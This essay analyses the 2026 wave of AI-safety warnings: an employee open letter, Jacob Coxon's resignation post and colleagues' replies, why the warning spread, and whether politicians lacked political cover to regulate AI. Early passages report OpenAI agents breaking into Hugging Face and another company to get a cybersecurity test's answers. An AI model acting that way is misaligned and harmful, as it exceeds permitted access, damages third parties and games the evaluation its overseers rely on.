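The letter followed months of unsettling disclosures, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists in order. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had taught itself to find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. On 4 June, it called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (2026) reports that the agents broke in to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.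 Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and most weren't defying their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reports. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. Still, 267 of the signatories, or 24%, were anonymous in the copy of the launch-day list that akrolsmir (2026) posted. Some of them may have feared strangers online or a future employer more than their own managers.

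Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. We would expect Anthropic's share to be higher if a chief executive's signature made signing safe, but the company also attracts people who already worry about AI.

By early August the number of signatures had risen 17% to 1,324, a figure quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. If many employees had been waiting for others to go first, a list of more than a thousand names should have brought in more of them. But the letter had circulated privately before its release, so a preference cascade could have finished by then.

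Neel Nanda, who had doubted that even 50 employees would call for a halt, signed the letter too. It doesn't call for a halt, so his prediction still stands. Mowshowitz thinks the mild wording let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger, while Nate Soares complained that it played the danger down. An employee who read the list learned that a thousand of her peers wanted the option of slowing down, but not how many of them feared extinction or wanted to slow down now.

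### Coxon's post and the replies

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent about three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. In a post on X he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept equity in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners.

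Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc dates the reply to the following day, but the posting times encoded in the two posts' X identifiers are only about 83 minutes apart.

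Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. Neither company immediately responded when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked for comment.

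Some company leaders had already called for a slower pace. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who warned that a real loss of control was possible. But on the day Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was full of doom.

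More people left that autumn, though not all by choice. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Four days later, New York magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They had left in different years and for different reasons, including military contracts, so Coxon did not set off their departures as a group. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews, argues that the eight had known about the danger all along and had lost trust in the companies and their leaders. If so, neither permission nor new evidence of danger fully explains why they left.

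### A comparison with too many differences

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with those of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026.

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | Over 100 million within days |
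| Main claim | OpenAI had put products ahead of safety | The world is in peril | AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by 2030 |
| Serving colleagues Lichtenberg names as agreeing | None | None | Hubinger, Marks and Benton |
| Had AI agents broken into other companies? | No known case | No known case | Yes |
| American opinion on data centres | Hardly an issue | Turning against them | Mostly opposed |

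Coxon's post drew more views than Sharma's even over the same length of time. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported that Coxon's post had over 150 million views on 10 September, two days after it appeared.

This comparison is not a good natural experiment, because everything in the table changed between February and September 2026 rather than just one thing. The messages also differed, since Leike described how a company behaved, whereas Coxon told the public what his colleagues believed. Coxon's post is therefore unusually close to the corrections of second-order beliefs in the field experiments.

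Sharma's post in February 2026 apparently reached fewer people than Leike's had in 2024, although AI had become far more capable and opposition to data centres was growing. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several other safety researchers publicly left their companies in the same week as Sharma. Stronger evidence and a more hostile public therefore did not reliably produce a bigger audience. However, Leike was better known, and he resigned from a company whose boardroom disputes were already news.

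### Drier ground

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He argues that the Hugging Face intrusion and AI's advances in mathematics dried the ground by leading people outside the industry to begin to think that AI might matter to them. He adds that fear is a simple story that people find hard to ignore. In his account, Coxon's resignation was an ordinary match, and Coxon did not know what would happen.

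Simple arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose half a million people see a post directly, and every 100 viewers bring in 50 more, who bring in 25, and so on. The total audience is 0.5 million / (1 − 0.5), or 1 million. If every 100 viewers bring in 92 more, the total is about 6 million, and if they bring in 99.5 more on average, it is 100 million.

| New viewers for every 100 | Total views |
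|---|---|
| 50 | 1 million |
| 92 | 6.25 million |
| 99.5 | 100 million |

So when people already share a post widely, an 8% rise in sharing can multiply its audience by 16. Real posts also spread through news coverage and X's own recommendations, but a huge difference in views probably still doesn't need a huge cause. Several small causes could have combined to produce it.

### Did colleagues' agreement make the difference?

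According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it. That may be right, but the timing makes it hard to check. His reply came within about 83 minutes, so almost everyone who saw the post could also have seen or heard about the reply. If he had replied two days later, we could compare how fast the post spread before and after.

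His agreement could have worked in two ways. It publicly showed everyone that a senior employee shared the worry, and it was also evidence that the worry was justified. Someone who has just quit may be bitter or mistaken, but a current employee has less reason to embarrass the company weeks before it sells shares to the public. Some readers disagreed and thought Anthropic was using fear as marketing.

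The estimates weren't new. Geoffrey Hinton had given a 10–20% chance of extinction, and Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". People who followed AI already knew this, but Axios reports that millions of others discovered it only that week. For them, the experts' worry was new information about the danger, so their reaction fits the evidence account at least as well.

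The permission account is more plausible for Anthropic's own staff, because they presumably knew about these estimates already. Three of them publicly agreed with Coxon after he had borne the consequences of speaking first. Forlini suggests that Coxon's vagueness may have made it easier for others to follow, because they wouldn't feel they had to offer proof.

But three people are a small cascade, and none of them needed much permission to speak out. They all did safety research at a company whose chief executive talks openly about catastrophe, and Hubinger had already signed the July letter under his own name.

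Coxon's description of his workplaces doesn't fit pluralistic ignorance well either. He said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race because they expected any rival to be less responsible. If he is right, telling them that their colleagues are worried would change little, because they are held back by doubt about what rivals will do. He thought people at OpenAI weren't concerned enough, because they hadn't fully taken in the stakes.

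Lambert doubts that the colleagues' agreement is strong evidence. He thinks that many, though perhaps not most, employees of the leading companies share Coxon's views, and that living among believers distorts their judgement. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks seriously.

### New evidence, old news

Coxon disclosed almost nothing about his employers that outsiders could check. Forlini quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg's complaint that the post revealed no non-public information and described no specific wrongdoing. This roughly fits the permission account's boldest prediction, that a warning can move people even when it contains little new information. But the post's content was new to much of its audience, and other evidence had emerged in the previous months.

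The intrusions are the strongest candidate, because they gave an abstract argument a real example. A mathematical result may have helped too. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The proof showed only that AI is powerful, but a reader who had heard about Hugging Face could easily connect that power with danger.

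The July letter fits this explanation poorly. It appeared one week after the disclosure about Hugging Face, while Coxon's post appeared seven weeks after the disclosure. The letter also had about a thousand signatories, including chief scientists, while Coxon's post came from one person. Yet Lichtenberg counts the letter among the episodes that never had the effect of Coxon's post. The letter fits equally poorly with the idea that the public responds when large numbers of insiders speak together. The most likely reason for the difference is the message, since the letter mentioned risks that might outrun our ability to control AI and Coxon said that everyone might die.

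### Data centres and campaigns

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against data centres, largely because of electricity bills. People angry about a data centre being built near their home have a reason to share bad news about the companies behind it, whatever they think about extinction. This would explain why Coxon did better than Sharma. It explains less about July, because most Americans already opposed local data centres by then. A breakdown of who shared the post would help test the explanation. If it is right, opponents of data centres should have shared the post much more than non-opponents with similar views about AI risk.

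Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards AGI, thinks the reaction was partly organised. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he argues that Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before he trained a frontier model. The movement tries to do the most good and often treats AI as a leading threat. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology that has reportedly received money from the movement's funds. In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from a foundation that supports the movement, though Goertzel admits the exact sum is now "online gossip". Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems sincere.

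*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in a Stanford student newspaper, makes a broader allegation of a premeditated effort to win support for a slowdown. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also blamed effective altruists for spreading doom, and that critics call this a distraction from the public's own worries.

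Lambert notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and suspects that he asked advocacy groups to spread the post. An interview with Daniel Kokotajlo on Joe Rogan's podcast also came out that day. But Lambert calls the coordination opportunistic rather than a mass campaign, and thinks nobody involved expected the post to spread so far.

If Coxon feared AI before he joined the industry, his resignation is weaker evidence that he saw something alarming inside it. But his background does little to explain why his post spread. Campaigners had been trying for years to make such warnings spread, so a campaign explains this post's greater reach only if that campaign was much better or much luckier than the others.

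Luck could explain much of why one resignation post spread further than another. Lichtenberg points out that an early boost from the right accounts, or from X's algorithm, can set off an availability cascade. With only three posts to compare, nobody can rule that out.

### The measurements nobody took

A combination of causes fits the record best. The intrusions and the anger about data centres probably made people more willing to share the warning, its bluntness helped, and chance and press coverage may have decided which warning spread widely. Hubinger's reply probably helped too, but view counts can't show how much. They also can't show whether the reply reassured people that worry was respectable or convinced them that the danger was real, or even whether readers believed the post.

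To separate permission from evidence, researchers would have needed to survey AI company staff anonymously in, say, June, August and October. They would have asked staff how dangerous they thought AI was, how worried they thought their colleagues were, and whether they would state their own views in public. Suppose that between June and October staff's own estimates of the danger had hardly changed, but their guesses about the share of colleagues who were worried had risen from 30% to 60%, and more of them had become willing to speak. That would be good evidence for the permission account. If their estimates of the danger had jumped after the July intrusion and their willingness to speak had risen too, the evidence account would be more plausible.

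Researchers could still run part of the test on the public. They could find people who never saw the post, show all of them Coxon's words, and add Hubinger's reply for a random half. They could also vary whether readers learned that 100 million others had seen the post. That number is not evidence about AI, so if learning it made people more willing to voice concern without changing their estimates of the danger, that would suggest it gave them permission to speak.

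### What changed inside the companies

The most dramatic change came before Coxon's post. Altman said the Hugging Face intrusion had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and Anthropic also took steps to pause training while it investigated its own incidents. Nolan links the pauses partly to growing concern among staff, but Altman's explanation is simpler and fits the dates. OpenAI's pause was over by 28 August, when the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

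Staff seem to have had more influence on their companies' politics. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees said they had helped bring this about. A company spokesperson said that what OpenAI saw in its own technology ultimately drove its positions. People close to the companies said executives were also responding to a political backlash and trying to shape rules they now considered inevitable.

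Curi says the researchers have influence because they are extremely hard to replace. Some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. Researchers with that much bargaining power can change a company's policy without changing what anyone there believes about AI or about their colleagues. They also risk less by dissenting than junior staff do, so their example may reassure junior staff less than it seems to.

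The firings on 1 October may have discouraged them further. OpenAI said the three safety employees had broken the "deep level of trust" that keeping its systems safe requires. The three said their dismissals could deter others from raising concerns or working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). Colleagues may become more cautious whichever side is right, as with the safety executive OpenAI fired in January.

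## Officials, voters and political cover

Elected officials who worry about AI have to think about how voters will react as well as what experts and colleagues say. In 2026 most American voters seemed to share the worry. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

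| Pollster and date | What respondents said | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, mid-September | Companies should slow down (43%) or stop (12%) | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, late September | Companies should slow down (47%) or stop (30%) until the safety of powerful systems can be evaluated | 77% | Not published | Not published |
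| AP-NORC, late September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, early October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

Wording probably explains much of the spread. About a week apart, CBS and Quinnipiac both asked what companies should do, yet 37% chose the current pace in the CBS poll and only 14% in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's question included a reason for slowing down and a point at which the slowdown would end. Someone who opposes an open-ended slowdown could easily agree to wait for safety tests.

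CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* says in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. "Slow down" was the most popular answer at 43%, but there is a majority only if the 12% who wanted to stop are included.

People can also think AI is moving too fast without fearing that it will kill them. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told them his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

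The public already supported regulation before September 2026. Fox News found a majority saying "too quickly" in January. In August 2025, the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that majorities in both parties favoured five proposals then before Congress, although respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. So an official who wanted to regulate AI had voters on her side at least a year before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, though she may not have known it.

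### How well officials read their voters

No published survey seems to have asked the public, legislators or legislators' staff how worried they think other people are about AI. A few have asked officials for their own views. According to HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI*, 77% of Republican aides and 96% of Democratic aides in one survey looked first to the government, rather than private industry, to regulate AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that a majority of local policymakers supported government oversight, and that Republicans moved to majority support between 2022 and 2023. Neither survey shows what these people thought their voters wanted, so evidence on that has to come from other issues.

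Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, asked roughly 1,800 American state legislators and candidates in 2014 what percentage of people in their districts would agree with various policies. They compared the answers with a large national survey. On average, politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their districts were, and Republicans did so by more.

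The last column of this table shows how much of each error would arise if every politician had guessed 50%, the same test as for the climate surveys.

| Policy | True support | Politicians' average estimate | Share of error explained if all guessed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | 96% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | 40% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | 94% |
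| Abortion always available by choice | 55% | 46% | 57% |
| Legal status for working illegal immigrants without felony convictions | 46% | 37% | None |
| Letting police question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38% | 50% | 99% |
| Letting employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% | All |

The 36-point error on background checks is the most striking result, but it is one of the easiest to explain by politicians guessing near 50%. The errors on assault rifles and on legal status for immigrants are better evidence of a real bias, because most or all of each error goes past 50% or away from it. Politicians did know something about their districts, since their estimates rose and fell with true opinion from one district to another, but in most places those estimates were too conservative.

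Congressional staff made similar mistakes. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports a 2016 survey of 101 senior aides. Ninety-one percent underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Aides whose bosses faced close elections were generally no more accurate than aides whose bosses held safe seats. Fewer than 10% of invited aides took part, though respondents resembled senior aides overall in most respects the researchers could check.

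The bias also appears outside the United States. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that 81% overestimated how conservative the public was. Immigration was an exception in Canada and Germany, where politicians overestimated how liberal voters were.

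The bias may be smaller than these studies suggest. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, had 788 Canadian municipal politicians place their average constituent on a left-right scale and also draw how all their constituents were spread along it. The averages calculated from the drawings were half as biased as the direct estimates. Politicians apparently know more about their voters than they can express in a single number.

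### Would officials underestimate concern about AI?

If the conservative bias extended to AI, politicians would probably underestimate support for regulation, because Democrats favour it more than Republicans do. But the immigration results show that the bias doesn't extend to every issue, and researchers disagree about its cause. Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians hear too much from conservatives. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their representative's office. Pilet and colleagues tested this explanation in other countries and found that conservatives there were not consistently more likely to contact politicians.

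Officials also tend to assume that voters agree with them. Every Democratic aide in the 2016 survey underestimated support for repealing President Obama's health law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Research on unelected policy professionals, discussed in an interview by the Niskanen Center, found that they also had a strong tendency to assume agreement, but showed less sign of a general conservative bias. If aides make the same assumption about AI, most of them should think voters want regulation, since most of them want it themselves. Pluralistic ignorance about public support for regulation therefore seems a doubtful explanation for Congress's failure to pass any.

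Officials could more easily misjudge how strongly people feel. According to Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, congressional offices generally log every call, letter and e-mail, and use the totals when deciding how to vote and which issues to work on. A voter who worries about AI but never contacts anyone doesn't appear in the log. If the people who do write about AI mostly work for companies, an office could know the national polls and still conclude that few of its own voters care. The aides they surveyed were also more likely to see a letter as representative of constituents if it came from a business than if it came from ordinary constituents.

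### How political cover could work

Political cover, also called a permission structure, is anything that lowers an official's risk of blame for taking a position. It is the permission account applied to politics. Suppose a senator thinks a bill to license advanced AI is a good idea, and on some scale sponsoring it is worth 2 to her. If people blame her for sponsoring it, she loses 10. She puts the chance of this at 30% if she acts alone, so she expects to lose 3, which is more than she would gain, and she does nothing. If colleagues from both parties join her and the chance falls to 10%, she expects to lose only 1, so she sponsors the bill without having changed her mind about AI.

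Expert warnings can lower an official's risk in supporting a bill because she can point to them if the bill turns out badly. They can also raise the risk of doing nothing. After a disaster, an official who had ignored a famous public warning couldn't say that nobody saw it coming. But while experts disagree, an official who opposes the bill can point to Yann LeCun just as easily as a supporter can point to Geoffrey Hinton.

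Support from the other party should also give officials cover, and AI seems well suited to bipartisan support. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) describes a poll in which 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI. This cover may be getting weaker, though. Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats used the Trump administration's resistance to regulation as a line of attack in the midterm elections, so a Republican who called for regulation would seem to be helping her opponents.

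The evidence is strongest for visible concern among constituents. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen phone calls, or one poll of constituents, changed how legislators voted. These results are consistent with political cover, but also with a simpler explanation, that legislators learned what voters wanted and voted that way to keep their seats.

Simply making the information available may achieve little. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 US legislators to look at data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did, and they were no more accurate afterwards. A figure about an upcoming vote may be harder to ignore than a general invitation to look at data. In another experiment, in *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate*, officials encouraged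 not to project their own views onto voters did so less, but were no better at identifying the majority view.

### Collecting legislators' signatures

A campaign can try to create political cover by showing legislators which of their colleagues support its position. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI meets members of Parliament individually and asks them to back a public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 parliamentarians had backed it.

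This resembles the conditional commitments that Bagiński and Buteau proposed for safety researchers, except that each politician signs without knowing how many will follow. If political cover matters, later signatures should be easier to get than early ones. That pattern alone wouldn't prove much, because campaigners also improve with practice and the news about AI became more alarming.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the list persuades anyone, though one would be fairly easy to run. Campaigners could give every legislator the same briefing, show the existing signatures to a random half, and then ask all of them to sign and to say how dangerous they think AI is. If the list raised the number of signatures but not the estimates of danger, that would be good evidence that it gives legislators political cover. Signing also commits a legislator to little, so a better measure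 of the campaign's effect would be whether signatories later voted differently from similar colleagues who hadn't signed.

### What politicians said in September

Lichtenberg reports that politicians responded to Coxon's warning within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg argues that the Overton window, the range of positions that politicians can safely hold, had widened to include talk of extinction.

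The speed gives this some support, since a former minister who calls for a treaty within two days has probably been thinking about one for longer. But journalists also look for politicians with something to say when a story is in the news, and they may have given new attention to people who had been saying much the same thing for months. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, was already working on legislation to pause AI development, so he had little need for political cover from Coxon.

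Cruz is a more interesting case because he had backed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. His remark could mean that he had long been worried and now felt safe saying so, or it could equally mean that he had just learned how likely some AI developers think human extinction is, and found it scary. Only a record of his views before September could show which is right.

At first glance, President Donald Trump's remarks seem to shift gradually with public opinion. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

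The change is smaller than those two remarks suggest. In September, while rejecting a slowdown, he said that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", according to Hendrix. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He seems to have become more willing to acknowledge the risk, but no more willing to restrict companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, which would be a reason to change his tone whatever he believed.

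### From speaking to legislating

By early December, members of Congress had put forward several serious proposals, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

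Three months is a short time for Congress to pass a law, so the lack of one is weak evidence that political cover failed. The shortage of Republican sponsors is more informative. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, although more than four in five Republican voters in the poll reported by Tech.co wanted Congress to address loss of control.

Passing a bill takes more support than speaking about a risk. Cruz could call the risk scary without anyone's agreement and lose little by it. A bill needs a majority in both chambers to agree on its text, or two thirds of each if the president vetoes it. A legislator who supports a bill despite expecting a veto takes a risk with little chance of achieving anything. The employees in the global game had the same problem, and learning that concern is respectable doesn't solve it.

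State legislators have faced fewer of these obstacles. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, they introduced 1,346 AI bills across 48 states in a single year. Introducing a bill isn't the same as passing it, and many of these bills probably have nothing to do with extreme risks, but the number makes it hard to argue that American politicians in general are afraid to take up AI.

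### Other reasons for inaction

Lobbying could hold back legislation even if every official felt free to speak. In a list experiment, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues estimated that about 45% of senior aides had changed their opinion of legislation after a group gave their boss a campaign contribution. Aides who had more contact with corporate and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership groups had less accurate beliefs about their constituents, so lobbying can work partly by causing misperceptions. It is less clear which way AI companies were pushing by autumn 2026, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the July letter and OpenAI had backed some state bills.

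Trump gives China as his reason, and told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Voters gave this less weight, with slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll calling competition with China a highly important goal for AI policy. If officials are sincere about it, doubt about a rival government is holding them back, much as Coxon said doubt about rival companies held back Anthropic's staff. American voters can't remove that doubt by showing that they are worried, though verified commitments from China might.

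Voters may also care too little about AI for it to affect how they vote. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and the same share of Republicans said she would have done about the same, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. If voters don't connect the issue with either party, neither has much to lose by neglecting it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and that existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The test predates the events of summer 2026, which may have changed how people respond. The pollster Verasight found that confirmed voters, especially those who vote in primaries, supported AI oversight more than non-voters did. That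 should make politicians take the issue somewhat more seriously than polls of all adults suggest.

The dispute over data centres shows how officials behave when voters care about an issue. Lichtenberg reports that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had welcomed data centres to their states. Over the summer of 2026, both moved to pause or restrict them. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Residents could see a building site and a higher electricity bill, and a governor could do something about both. Politicians in both parties changed course within months, even though experts had not agreed that data centres were dangerous. This suggests that low salience among voters explains the slow progress of federal AI laws better than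 fear of ridicule does.

Some officials may want to act but not know which bill to support. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that Congress lacks technical talent, "especially on the right". An aide who can't tell whether a proposed safety test would work has a good reason to wait, and she needs expertise to decide.

Others simply disagree. Only 41% of Republicans in the CBS poll wanted companies to slow down or stop, so a Republican legislator who votes against a slowdown may be representing her voters. She may also agree with Cruz that the risk is frightening but think a new federal regulator would make things worse.
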